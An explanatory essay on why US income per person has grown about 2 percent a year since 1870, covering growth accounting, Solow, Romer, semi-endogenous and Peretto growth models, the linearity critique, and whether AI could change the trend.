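# Steady 2 percent growth at the economic frontier since 1870, and what it says about future growth

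## What has grown at 2 percent, and how it is measured

Income per person in the United States has risen by an average of about 2 percent a year since 1870. For most of that time, the United States has had the most advanced technology and the highest income per person of any large economy, a position economists call the frontier. Theorists design growth models to reproduce this steady rate, and forecasters often start from it when they look decades ahead.

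The standard graph of this growth, from Stanford economist Charles Jones's *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2015), shows American GDP per person rising nearly 17-fold, from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Real gross domestic product (GDP) is the inflation-adjusted value of the goods and services that labour and property located in a country produce, according to *Real Gross Domestic Product* by the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the American figures. GDP per person is that total divided by the population. Statisticians subtract nothing for machines that wear out or resources that run down, according to the notes to the World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for the United States*. GDP per person is also an average, so it can rise without the typical household gaining much.

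U.S. GDP per person grew 1.9 percent a year between 2014 and 2025, from about $57,100 to $70,000, which brings the rise since 1870 to roughly 20-fold. These figures divide output in the Bureau's quarterly *Real Gross Domestic Product* table by the population in its *Population* table, and are in 2017 dollars rather than the 2009 dollars Jones uses. GDP per person was 2.3 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and 1.9 percent higher in the second, according to the Bureau's *Real gross domestic product per capita*.

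### The straight line

On an ordinary chart, equal distances up the page stand for equal amounts of money, and steady percentage growth bends upward: 2 percent of $3,000 is $60, while 2 percent of $70,000 is $1,400. On a logarithmic scale equal distances stand for equal ratios. The marks on Jones's axis read 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and so on up to 64,000, all the same distance apart. If income starts at y₀ and grows at a rate g, then after t years

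log y = log y₀ + t × log(1 + g)

which is a straight line whose slope depends only on the growth rate. A bend in the line is a change in the growth rate. A step up or down with the same slope afterwards is a gain or loss that growth neither undoes nor adds to.

Income growing at rate g doubles in T years, where (1 + g)ᵀ = 2. At 2 percent, T is 35 years. The usual shortcut is to divide 70 by the percentage rate. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, uses it in reverse, so that anything that doubles every T years is growing at about 70/T percent a year. Income doubled slightly more than four times in the 144 years from 1870 to 2014, which gives the 17-fold rise. "About 2 percent" is a more precise claim than it may sound, because small differences in the rate compound. Over the 155 years to 2025, growth of 1 percent would have multiplied income by less than 5, and growth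 of 3 percent by nearly 100.

Still, a logarithmic chart can make growth look steadier than it is. After the entrepreneur Patrick Collison asked why American growth looks so smooth, the research blog Nintil built an artificial series from an exponential, some noise, four temporary bumps and surges, and a growth rate that rises by a tenth in 1950. An exponential curve still fits the series well. American population growth fell by two thirds, from about 1.8 percent a year in the 1950s to 0.6 percent a year between 2015 and 2025, yet the slowdown is easy to miss on a logarithmic chart of the whole period. The table below therefore gives the growth rates themselves. All but the last row are Jones's. The last row comes from the Bureau's population count and its *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)*, an annual index of total output that starts in 1929.

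| Period | Growth of US GDP per person, percent a year |
|---|---|
| 1870–2007 | 2.03 |
| 1870–1929 | 1.76 |
| 1929–2007 | 2.23 |
| 1900–1950 | 2.06 |
| 1950–2007 | 2.16 |
| 1950–1973 | 2.50 |
| 1973–1995 | 1.82 |
| 1995–2001 | 2.55 |
| 2001–2007 | 1.72 |
| 2007–2025 | 1.27 |

Jones measured the main periods from one business-cycle peak to another, because starting from a slump exaggerates the growth that follows, as the Great Depression shows. He puts the fall in GDP per person after 1929 at nearly 20 percent in four years, while the Bureau's current figures put it closer to 29 percent. Measured from the 1933 low, growth up to 2007 was 2.8 percent a year, compared with 2.2 percent from the 1929 peak. Income per person had already passed that peak by 1939, and long-run growth continued.

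The same caution applies to the update to 2025. Growth since 2014 looks healthy partly because the starting point was low, so soon after the 2008 financial crisis. Since the 2007 peak, GDP per person has grown by less than 1.3 percent a year, which leaves it about 12 percent below where 2 percent growth would have taken it.

How much the other differences in the table matter depends partly on how long they last. Over a century, growth at 1.76 percent multiplies income by 5.7, while growth at 2.23 percent multiplies it by 9. Jones reads the table as steady growth with some interesting variation. That seems fair for the average over 150 years, but less obviously so for every generation's experience. Statisticians have tested this formally.

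The early part of the line also rests on weaker evidence. Official American accounts start in 1929. For earlier years, Jones used estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison in his 2015 chart and a different historical dataset, by Robert Barro and José Ursúa, in his 2023 chart. The two charts look much alike. Nintil argues that the smoothness is not an artefact of one agency's methods, because GDP figures from the World Bank, the OECD, Maddison and others broadly agree. That agreement gives the argument some support, but only limited support, since the international compilers work largely from the same national accounts. Nintil makes a stronger argument that nothing in the definition of real GDP forces it to grow exponentially, and that in many times and places it has stagnated or shrunk.

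The straightness is puzzling given how much technology changed over the period. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, starts his account in the 1870s, when Thomas Edison was just beginning his experiments with electric lighting. Fifty years later, electricity had transformed factories and cities. The internal combustion engine, airplanes, vacuum tubes, antibiotics, transistors, semiconductors, personal computers and the internet arrived during those years or later. Several of these are general-purpose technologies, which people use across the whole economy, keep improving and build further inventions on. Some automated parts of research. In the passage that Conversable Economist quotes in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones concludes that none of them appears to have changed the long-run growth rate. But he thinks it distinctly possible that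 automating intelligence will.

### Output per person, output per hour and the residual

GDP per person is one of three measures that writers on this subject use, sometimes as if they were interchangeable. The second is labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. The two are tied together by simple multiplication:

GDP per person = output per hour × hours worked per person

A country can therefore raise its GDP per person without getting better at producing things, if more of its people take jobs or work longer. This happened in the United States in the later twentieth century, when many more women entered paid work. Growth of this kind cannot go on indefinitely, because there is a limit to the share of people who can be in work.

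The third measure, total factor productivity (TFP), is the output an economy gets from a given amount of equipment and skills. It isolates one of three reasons output per hour can rise, the others being that workers have more equipment or that they have more education and experience. Economists don't observe TFP directly, so they measure output, capital and labour, calculate how much of the growth in output is accounted for by growth in capital and labour, and call the remainder TFP growth. Robert Solow made this method, called growth accounting, famous in 1957.

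Jones's version starts from a production function, an equation that links output to inputs:

Y = A × M × K^α × H^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is physical capital and H is human capital (labour adjusted for skill). A is the stock of knowledge, and M is anything else that affects how productively the economy uses its inputs, such as how well it matches people to jobs. A and M together make up TFP. The exponent α lies between zero and one and sets how strongly output responds to capital.

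One could do the accounting straight from this equation, and many economists do. The trouble is that better technology itself leads firms to invest more. Suppose α is one third, and output per hour and capital per hour both grow at 2 percent. The straightforward method credits capital with a third of the growth, 0.67 percentage points, and TFP with 1.33. But if firms bought the extra capital only because technology had made it worth buying, then technology was behind all of it. Jones therefore divides both sides by Y^α and rearranges, so that capital enters only as a ratio to output:

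Y/L = (K/Y)^(α/(1−α)) × (H/L) × Z

L is hours worked, and Z is TFP rescaled to (A × M)^(1/(1−α)), which economists call labour-augmenting TFP. In the example the ratio of capital to output is constant, so capital's contribution is zero and Z accounts for the full 2 percent. Both methods describe the same economy, so two different figures for TFP growth may reflect a difference in method rather than a disagreement about the facts.

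Applied to American private business, the second method gives the following, in percentage points a year.

| Period | Output per hour | TFP (labour-augmenting) | Skills and make-up of the workforce | Capital relative to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–2013 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1948–1973 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 1973–1990 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1990–1995 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
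| 1995–2000 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2007–2013 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

TFP accounts for about 80 percent of the growth over the whole period and nearly all the change in growth from one subperiod to the next. Output per hour grew faster than GDP per person partly because the output-per-hour figures leave out government, where statisticians assume, more or less by convention, that productivity does not grow.

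The TFP column varies widely, dropping from 3.2 points to 0.8 after 1973 and climbing back to 2.3 in the late 1990s. Growth in GDP per person fell much less over roughly the same periods, from 2.5 percent to 1.8 and back to about 2.5, partly because employment rose. The 150-year regularity is therefore in GDP per person, and these figures don't support a claim of 150 years of constant technological progress.

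In his 2023 paper, Jones similarly broke down growth in GDP per person since the 1950s. Of the 2 percentage points of annual growth, he attributes 1.3 to TFP, 0.5 to education, 0.2 to the larger share of the population in work, and none to the ratio of capital to output. He gets the education figure by combining the rise in the workforce's average schooling, just under a year per decade, with the effect of a year of schooling on productivity, around 6 percent. The residual in the table is larger, 2.0 points out of 2.5, because it covers a different sector, uses a different output measure and makes a smaller allowance for skills. Some difference of this kind is unavoidable, because TFP includes the effect of any input the economist doesn't count. Moses Abramovitz, one of the first to calculate this residual, called it a measure of our ignorance.

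### Why total and world output look different

The steady 2 percent is the growth rate of GDP per person. Growth in total GDP also depends on population growth, which has varied far more over long periods. Between 1929 and 2025, total American GDP grew by about 3.2 percent a year, of which population growth accounted for 1.1 percentage points and growth in GDP per person for 2.1.

Before the Industrial Revolution, nearly all growth in total output went into population. When harvests improved, more children survived, and the larger population brought income per person back to its earlier level. In Jones's long-run figures, which cover Western Europe and the United States together, income per person only doubled between the year 1 and 1820. From 1500 to 1820 it grew by 0.15 percent a year, while population grew by 0.28 percent. These rates rose to 1.24 and 1.01 percent from 1820 to 1900, and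 were 1.94 and 0.76 percent from 1900 to 2006. Added together, they imply that total output grew by about 0.4, 2.3 and 2.7 percent a year in the three periods. Growth has therefore accelerated since 1500, and was steady only in the last part of that time.

Growth in world output also includes catch-up growth. A poorer country can adopt technology that richer countries already have, so it can grow much faster than 2 percent for decades. If half of world output comes from frontier countries growing at 2 percent and half from countries catching up at 6 percent, world output grows at 4 percent. As the second group's share of output increases, the world rate rises further, even though no country has sped up. It falls back once those countries have caught up. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, can therefore hold both that growth in frontier GDP per person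 has been constant for 150 years and that growth in world output has accelerated enormously over 10,000 years. The two claims are compatible because they concern different quantities and different spans of time.

### The United States as the frontier

Jones defines the frontier as the richest set of countries in any period and uses the United States to represent it over the last century or so. The choice is convenient because the country is large, its records are good, and no war has wrecked its industry since the 1860s. But the series starts in 1870, and Britain was the leader until about 1900.

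American income per person was below Britain's in 1870 and had overtaken it a generation later, so some of the early American growth was catch-up. A series that followed the leader, Britain first and then the United States, would start from a higher level in 1870 and rise more slowly to 1900. American growth before 1929 was only 1.76 percent, and growth at the frontier was presumably slower still. The starting date also affects the average. Using Maddison's data, Nintil finds average American growth of 1.95 percent since 1870 but 1.76 percent since 1800, which implies roughly 1.4 percent from 1800 to 1870.

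Growth in Western Europe has been less steady. Two world wars set its economies far back. They grew very fast for about 25 years after 1945, as they rebuilt and adopted American methods, and then slowed. This is consistent with steady growth at the frontier, because countries behind it can grow faster while they catch up. But it leaves the evidence for steadiness coming mostly from the United States, which economists chose knowing that it had ended up at the frontier.

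Economists draw three conclusions from this record. Some think growth is in a stable mode that will persist or end only in a rare jump. Conversable Economist asks anyone predicting a resurgence or a collapse to respect a trend that has lasted through so much. Others, including Davidson, see the steady growth as a pause in a much older acceleration, which a new driver such as AI could restart. The third view, which Jones set out in 2023, is that 2 percent growth was a temporary balance that depended on rising levels of schooling and research, and that growth will fade as those stop rising.

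## Why growth theory treats exponential growth as normal

Those three readings rest on different theories of why growth was steady, but the theories all start from six "stylized facts" that the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor listed in 1961. These are broad regularities that economists had found in twentieth-century national accounts. Jones and Romer (2010) restate them in *The New Kaldor Facts*. Output per worker grows at a sustained rate, and so does capital per worker. The return on capital is stable, and so is the ratio of capital to output. Workers and owners of capital receive stable shares of national income. Growth rates vary appreciably among fast-growing countries, over a range of about 2 to 5 percent.

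All but the last of these describe an economy that grows while its proportions stay the same. Economists call this a balanced growth path. Output and capital grow at the same constant rate, and technology also grows at a constant rate. Reproducing this path became a basic requirement for growth models. Jones and Romer see no interesting debate left about what a model needs to meet it.

The test covers a particular period, though. When Jones and Romer drew up a new list covering a much longer period, they included the acceleration of growth over thousands of years. A theorist who designs a model to settle on a balanced path has already chosen which period to treat as normal.

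### Why more machines are not enough

Robert Solow and Trevor Swan each published a model in 1956 that fits Kaldor's facts about a single economy. In a common form it reads:

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

As before, Y is output and K is capital; L is labour and A is technology. People invest a fixed fraction of output, and a fixed fraction of the capital wears out each year.

If technology and the workforce stay fixed, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, because the same people have to run it. If α is one third, doubling the capital raises output by only 26 percent. Investment also rises by 26 percent, but the investment needed to replace worn-out machines doubles. As Etro describes it, growth slows until investment only replaces what has worn out. Saving more doesn't prevent this. Doubling the saving rate eventually raises output by 41 percent, but then growth stops again.

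A rough calculation shows how soon growth would reach the limit. To raise output by 2 percent a year through capital alone, firms would have to increase their capital by 6.1 percent a year. If capital starts out worth three years' output and wears out at 5 percent a year, investment takes a third of output at the beginning and all of it after 28 years, leaving people nothing to consume.

If technology improves at a constant rate g, the model produces all five of Kaldor's facts about a single economy. Better technology makes additional machines worth buying again, so capital grows too, and output per worker and capital per worker both settle at growth rate g. The ratio of output to capital is then constant, and so is the return on capital, which equals α × Y/K. Capital's share of income is α throughout.

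But nothing in the Solow model explains why technology improves by g percent a year, or why g should be the same in 1990 as in 1890. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, describe technology in Solow's model as "falling from the sky". They recover Solow's version of technology as a special case of their own model, where technology is multiplied by the same number each year no matter how many people do research.

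Most of the papers Davidson looked at that project world output to 2100 took technology from outside the model, typically assuming that it would advance at a constant rate. A projection built on that assumption can't count as theoretical support for steady growth, because the modeller assumed steady growth from the start.

### Ideas as the engine

In 1990 Paul Romer made technology part of what the growth model explains. He relied on the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning any number of people can use the same idea at once without using it up. Jones and Romer illustrate this with a carpenter building a house. The land, the measuring tape and the carpenter's skill can be used on only one house at a time, but every carpenter in the world can simultaneously use the rule that a triangle with sides of three, four and five units contains a right angle.

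Because ideas are nonrival, a country can double its output by doubling its factories and workers and reusing the same ideas. If it doubles its stock of ideas as well, output more than doubles. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, since a larger population leaves less land and fewer machines for each person but doesn't leave fewer ideas. Nonrivalry also means that if competition drove every price down to the cost of making one more unit, firms would have nothing left to pay inventors. Some prices have to stay above that cost if private firms are to do research.

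With S for the number of researchers, Romer's equation for technology amounts to this:

new ideas per year = θ × S × A

The constant θ measures how productive researchers are. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, which is θ × S. A fixed number of researchers therefore improves technology by the same percentage every year, no matter how advanced it already is.

Romer's theory explained steady growth, but it also implied that doubling the number of researchers should double the growth rate, and that growth should keep speeding up as the population grows. Economists call this a scale effect.

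Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that growth had not sped up as research effort increased, contrary to Romer's model. According to Phil Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, populations grew greatly over the last century, and the proportion of people doing research and the share of GDP spent on it grew even faster, but the growth rate of income per person did not rise. If research effort grew by 4 percent a year for 80 years, it would end up 23 times larger, and under Romer's equation growth would rise from 2 percent to 46 percent.

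The equation could still be right if researchers became less productive for some unrelated reason, but this drag would have to increase at nearly the same rate as research effort, decade after decade, to keep growth steady. Trammell mentions two candidates. Patrick Collison suggests that red tape and cultural change held researchers back, and in a 2007 paper by Dinopoulos and Syropoulos, rent-seeking grows along with research capacity and offsets it. Either could be part of the explanation.

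### Research that gets harder

Jones's own answer was that each advance makes the next one harder to find. In a form he has used since:

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ allows for duplication. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles progress, and if it is lower, researchers partly repeat each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, raising technology by 1 percent cuts the growth that a given research effort produces by about 3 percent.

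Let research effort grow at a rate g_S and technology at a rate g_A. The term S^λ then rises at λ × g_S a year, which pushes growth up, while A^(−β) shrinks at β × g_A a year, which pulls it down. Growth is constant only when the two cancel:

λ × g_S = β × g_A, and therefore g_A = λ × g_S / β

If research effort grows at 4 percent a year, with λ = 1 and β = 3, technology grows at 4/3, or about 1.3 percent a year. That progress makes further progress 4 percent harder each year, and the 4 percent growth in research effort is just enough to offset this.

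Growth converges to this rate. If technology were growing at 2 percent, difficulty would rise by 6 percent a year while research effort rose by only 4 percent, so growth would slow to 1.3 percent. Growth below 1.3 percent would speed up, because research effort would rise faster than difficulty. In Romer's model β = 0, so difficulty doesn't rise as technology advances, and a growing research effort raises the growth rate without limit.

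The constant θ does not appear in the result, so making researchers permanently more productive does not change the long-run growth rate. Le Van and colleagues get the same result in a model with capital and research spending. In their model, research efficiency, the saving rate and the share of resources going to research all affect the level of income, but long-run growth depends on population growth and the exponents.

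Growth takes a long time to settle at its long-run rate, though. Suppose, in the example above, a government doubles the number of researchers overnight, and research effort then goes back to growing at 4 percent a year. Growth jumps from 1.3 to 2.7 percent, then falls to about 1.6 percent after 25 years and 1.4 percent after 50. Technology ends up 26 percent above its old path. For several decades, anyone looking at the data could mistake this one-off gain for a permanently higher growth rate.

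Economists call the theory semi-endogenous because it models research but takes population growth, the ultimate driver of research, as given. The share of people who do research can't rise above 100 percent, so in the long run research effort can't grow faster than the population. Forecasts of a slowdown start from this theory, because it implies that research inputs can't keep growing as they have.

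Population growth slowed during the twentieth century while income growth did not slow much, which appears to count against the theory. Davidson treats this as only weak evidence, because other changes over the same period would have kept effective research effort growing faster than population. A larger share of workers moved into research, schooling rose, more countries reached the frontier, and employers opened skilled jobs to women and to people of colour. The reply is reasonable, but so many offsetting factors make the theory hard to test.

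Difficulty in finding ideas doesn't always lead to smooth growth either. Le Van and colleagues model growth in yearly steps and let old knowledge become obsolete. If the stock of knowledge gets ahead of its balanced path, new ideas can become so hard to find that they no longer replace what is becoming obsolete. The stock then falls, which makes discoveries easier, and it overshoots in the other direction. These swings die out when the feedback is moderate, but if it is strong enough, periods of high and low innovation can alternate indefinitely. They call the parameter values behind their more complex cycles a theoretical stress test, so the cycles shouldn't be taken as a description of the United States. But the result does mean that an economy with a balanced path won't necessarily follow it.

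### Why constant growth needs an exact value

In 1999 Jones set out a broader complaint, which economists call the linearity critique. Models that produce constant growth usually do so only when some parameter has exactly the right value. To see this in Romer's case, put an exponent on the stock of ideas:

new ideas per year = θ × S × A^φ

Romer set φ, which is 1 − β in Jones's notation, at exactly 1. The table shows the equation's solutions for other values of φ, with research effort held constant and growth starting at 2 percent.

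| Value of φ | Growth after 150 years | What happens eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 percent | growth fades towards zero |
| 0.95 | 1.7 percent | growth fades towards zero, halving in the first 1,000 years |
| 1 | 2.0 percent | growth stays at 2 percent |
| 1.05 | 2.4 percent | technology becomes infinite after 1,000 years |
| 1.5 | none, since the equation breaks down first | technology becomes infinite after 100 years |

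Davidson explains why nobody should expect exactly 1. Progress gets harder as people use up the easy discoveries, which economists call "fishing out." But existing technology, such as the internet, also helps researchers discover more, which economists call "standing on shoulders." Davidson compares expecting the two effects to cancel to breaking one tennis player's arm and the other's leg and expecting an even match, since how quickly the easy discoveries run out has little to do with how useful old inventions are to researchers.

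Models without research have the same problem. Etro notes that capital accumulation can sustain growth by itself if the return on additional capital stays constant instead of falling. In 1962, Marvin Frankel got this result by assuming that workers' productivity rises in exact proportion to the capital each of them uses. Part of the gain comes from having more machines and part from what people learn by using them, and the two must add up to exactly that proportion. Solow later remarked that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to expect such luck. In his 1988 model of human capital, Robert Lucas assumed that people who know twice as much learn exactly twice as fast. Davidson asks why they should not learn 1.9 or 2.1 times as fast.

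The critique is sound for growth that continues forever, but it has less force over a century. In the table, φ values of 0.95 and 1.05 both produce 150 years of growth that would be hard to distinguish from a steady 2 percent, given how much measured growth varies between periods. A forecast for 2100 therefore requires only that φ be close to 1. Still, nothing guarantees that fishing out and standing on shoulders nearly cancel. And since research effort has grown many times over, φ = 1 would have produced soaring growth.

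The table also shows that a steady growth record is weak evidence about the distant future. Davidson argues that even if Frankel's model were literally true, steady twentieth-century growth would not imply that growth will be constant in the long run.

Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that, in a wide class of models, steady growth always requires some condition that typical parameter values do not satisfy. Davidson thinks this leaves open whether a given condition is implausible, and Growiec agreed in private discussion. There are good reasons to expect some exact conditions to hold. For example, doubling every factory, worker and plot of land should exactly double output, because a country can copy what it has.

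Jones's semi-endogenous model also has an exact condition, but it applies to population, which has to grow in proportion to its own size. He defended this in 1997 on biological grounds, since each new generation comes from the existing one. Small errors elsewhere in the model have limited effects. Davidson points out that if φ drifted between, say, −3 and 1, growth would vary without collapsing or exploding. But the United Nations expects population growth to slow considerably this century, which would break the condition that makes the model a good account of past growth.

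### New firms as a stabiliser

Trammell uses the term "second-wave endogenous models" for a rival group of theories meant to explain why growth stays constant whether or not population grows. These models separate improving existing products from inventing new kinds. As population grows, entrepreneurs introduce more products, so each product has about the same number of researchers as before. Products then improve at a constant rate, and a larger population mainly brings more variety.

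Early versions produced constant growth only if the number of products rose in exact proportion to population and φ equaled 1 for each product. Peretto (2018), in *Robust endogenous growth*, claims that constant growth does not require such exact values. In his model, it occurs for what he calls a "thick set" of parameter values, and the economy returns to it wherever it starts.

In Peretto's model, each firm can invest in improving its own technology, and the returns to doing so increase as technology advances. With a fixed number of firms, growth would accelerate until output became infinite. But people also start new firms when that is profitable, which spreads the economy's research over more products, so each product improves more slowly. Just enough new firms enter to cancel the acceleration.

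Davidson admires the paper but doubts that it succeeds, partly because its model requires the number of firms to grow faster than population, while a few companies dominate search engines, chip production, pharmaceuticals and meat packing. This objection is weaker if "firms" in the model stand for products. The model also has the startling implication that ordinary entrepreneurship holds back limitless wealth, since output would become infinite within a finite time if a government banned new firms and people kept investing the same share of output in research.

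He also suspects that the model still depends on a hidden exact value. Peretto assumes that the fixed cost of operating a firm is proportional to technology. He confirmed to Davidson that growth would no longer be constant if the cost instead rose with technology to the power 0.9, and thought the same was likely at 1.1. Davidson concedes that proportionality may be a natural assumption, since without it fixed costs might end up as either none or all of the cost of production.

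Trammell believes that Peretto does escape the linearity critique, but he takes the objection about variety further. He finds that in almost all second-wave models, a country could reach infinite output in arbitrarily little time by rapidly reducing the number of products. A constant number of researchers per product keeps that product improving at a constant rate, so moving the same researchers onto fewer products makes each one improve faster. By assumption, consumers will accept enough of the remaining products in place of the discontinued ones. Friction would stop anyone from doing this literally, but a milder version should still bring enormous gains, and any country, or even a firm or a foundation, could have tried it. This objection seems more serious than that of a hidden exponent, because it concerns what the models imply about the world today.

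According to Trammell, only a 1998 model by Alwyn Young avoids the problem. Young assumed that adding researchers to a single product brings severely diminishing returns.

Massari and Peretto (2026), in *Super-robust endogenous growth*, allow the returns to firms' knowledge to be increasing, constant or decreasing for the economy as a whole. Those returns affect profits, profits affect how many firms enter, and the resulting changes in market share bring each firm back to constant returns. They also test for increasing returns, under which an economy far from its steady state should converge more slowly than one nearby. Using a panel of countries since the industrial revolution, they find evidence of increasing returns. This supports the part of the model that could make growth explode. It is less direct evidence that firm entry stabilises growth, since they use the model itself to infer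 the returns from patterns of convergence.

Evidence on research productivity hasn't settled the dispute either. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed in 2020 that sustaining exponential improvement took growing research effort even in individual products, which seems to support Jones. But Trammell cites a 2025 reply by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who note that entrepreneurs may replace a product that has become hard to improve with a new one that is easier to improve. Trammell guesses that the growing difficulty of research explains most, but not all, of the long fall in progress per unit of research effort.

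Cozzi proposes treating the two theories as parts of a single framework, and finds that one of them alone determines the long-run growth rate. In related work, he argues that growth remains semi-endogenous in the long run if the semi-endogenous mechanism is essential to innovation, even if there is an unknown third source of growth. If there is no third source, he tests whether the mechanism is essential by asking whether less research consistently leads to fewer innovations.

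### Steady growth from continuing automation

All these models leave out the obvious fact that machines keep taking over work from people, which ought to upset a balanced growth path. Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1961 that on such a path, technology has to act as if it multiplied the number of workers, unless the production function has the special form that Solow's does above. Yet much of the visible progress is in machines.

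Benjamin Jones and Liu (2024), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, separate two kinds of improvement in machines. Machines take over additional tasks, and they get better at the tasks they already do. Together these improvements can keep growth balanced, even though all the progress is in capital.

Suppose a product takes 100 tasks, all indispensable. Machines do 50 and people do 50, at $1 per task, so capital accounts for half the cost. Then machines become twice as productive. Their 50 tasks now cost $25, and capital's share falls to a third, because people don't buy more of a task when it gets cheaper. Next, firms automate 17 of the 50 manual tasks. Machines now do 67 tasks for about $33, people do the other 33 for $33, and capital's share is back to half. The product now costs about $67 instead of $100. If machines keep improving at a steady rate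 and firms keep automating a suitable fraction of the remaining manual tasks, the product's cost eventually falls at a steady percentage rate.

Automation can therefore continue for generations without growth speeding up. Benjamin Jones and Liu also use their framework to address why computing has had such a limited effect on the whole economy. In the example, cheaper machine work brings ever smaller savings unless firms also find new tasks to automate. Growth stays steady only because these two kinds of progress keep pace with each other, and nothing in the example ensures that they will. If automation advanced faster, capital's share and the growth rate could both rise.

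### How far theory supports extrapolation

Extrapolating over a decade or two is fairly reasonable. In the semi-endogenous model, a sudden jump in research effort changes growth at once, but a change in how fast research effort grows takes decades to have its full effect. If research effort in the earlier example began to grow at 2 percent a year instead of 4, growth would fall from 1.3 percent to about 1.1 percent after ten years, 1.0 percent after twenty, and eventually 0.7 percent. Models that assume steady technology predict no slowdown. But a forecast for 2100 needs a reason why growth was steady and grounds for thinking that the reason will still apply. The number of models with a balanced growth path provides little reassurance, since models had to reproduce Kaldor's facts to be taken seriously.

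Davidson thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that exponential population growth ultimately explains recent exponential income growth. Because he expects population growth to slow, he gives only about a 25 percent chance that frontier income will keep growing at around 2 percent a year until 2100. In that estimate, he allows for the possibility that Peretto is right, that Davidson himself missed a model, or that economists haven't discovered the mechanism. The last possibility deserves some weight, because decades of failure to find a convincing explanation for steady growth could mean that the theory is immature, though they could also mean that the steadiness is temporary, as Davidson suspects.

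His preferred theory also allows growth well above 2 percent. The term S in the semi-endogenous equation stands for effective research effort, which has so far come from people. If S grows more slowly as populations level off, so does income. If machines could do the research and produce the output that pays for more machines, S would grow with the economy. Davidson finds that the same models then predict explosive growth.

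## The view that 2 percent growth is a stable mode

The case for expecting 2 percent growth to continue starts from how well a simple extrapolation would have worked in the past, and it doesn't require choosing among these theories. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, imagined an economist in 1929 who plots American GDP per person since 1880 on a logarithmic scale, fits a straight line and extends it to 1987. The line overshoots actual income in 1987 by only about 5 percent, so growth after 1929 was, if anything, slightly slower than before. Jones credits the idea to David Weil, who got it from Lawrence Summers.

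An error of 5 percent after 58 years means the forecast growth rate was off by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. If growth had risen by one percentage point in 1929 and stayed there, the forecast would have been more than 40 percent too low. The forecast was this close even though the economist could not have known about the Depression, the Second World War, nuclear power or the computer.

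Jones's statistical tests support the same conclusion, though less firmly than the picture suggests. Growth averaged 1.81 percent a year from 1880 to 1929 and 1.91 percent from 1950 to 1987, a difference that chance could easily produce. But annual growth varies so much that the tests can't rule out a large change. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88.

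The 5 percent figure also depends on the data available in the early 1990s. In the newer data that Jones used in 2015, growth was 1.76 percent before 1929 and 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007. A forecast that extended the earlier rate from 1929 would have put income in 2007 about 30 percent too low. That error is much larger, but the forecast would still have been useful, because income rose more than fivefold over those 78 years. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) claims only that a constant trend fits reasonably well as a first approximation.

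### Shocks that did not change the slope

Growth recovered from depression and war, which may not be surprising because both were temporary. Stronger evidence comes from changes that lasted. Between the early 1950s and the late 1980s, American investment in equipment rose from 4.4 to 7.2 percent of GDP. The average adult had 9.3 years of schooling in 1950 and 12.6 in 1986. The number of scientists and engineers doing research and development grew from fewer than 200,000 to almost a million. Each of these changes should have raised the growth rate permanently, according to at least one growth theory popular at the time, but growth did not rise. Jones concluded that either such changes have no permanent effect on growth, or their effects had cancelled out by an "astonishing coincidence."

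He also used data from 15 rich countries since 1950 to estimate how long a change in investment affects growth. When a country permanently raised investment by 1 percent of GDP, growth increased for at most eight to ten years, and most of the gain came in the first year. Growth then returned to its old rate, leaving income about 1 percent higher than it would otherwise have been.

Taxes may be another example, though Jones did not test them. The United States had no permanent federal income tax before 1913. The top rate reached 94 percent in 1944 and had fallen to 28 percent by 1988. The chart shows no obvious change in growth around those dates.

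Other rich countries fit the pattern less well. Jones compared 1900–1929 with 1950–1987 in 14 of them and found a statistically significant rise in growth in six, including a rise of 4 percentage points in Japan. War had badly damaged all of these except Australia, and he suggests that rebuilding temporarily raised growth in those five.

The more awkward problem is that the cancelling out may be real. In Jones's own semi-endogenous theory, research effort has to keep growing just to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. If so, the fivefold increase in researchers helped keep growth at 2 percent, rather than being a shock that the economy absorbed, so the trend is less secure than its history suggests.

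### AI as business as usual

In a talk in February 2026, Jones applied this record to AI in a scenario he called "business as usual." Growth has stayed at about 2 percent through 150 years of automation, from electricity to smartphones. He suggested that those inventions may have kept growth from slowing. AI would then be the latest such invention and would let 2 percent growth continue for a while longer.

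On this view, any single technology raises growth only for a limited time. Electrifying a country's factories raises output while the work is under way, but once every factory has electricity, that source of growth is gone. An economy needs something new to replace it if growth is to continue at the same rate. People who expect AI to add to the 2 percent therefore have the wrong baseline, according to this view, because growth without AI would be below 2 percent.

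The history of computing makes this easier to believe. Conversable Economist asks what someone in 1970 would have predicted if told that computing power would become 100 million times cheaper over the next half-century. Predicting that most workers would become obsolete would have seemed at least as sensible as predicting 2 percent growth.

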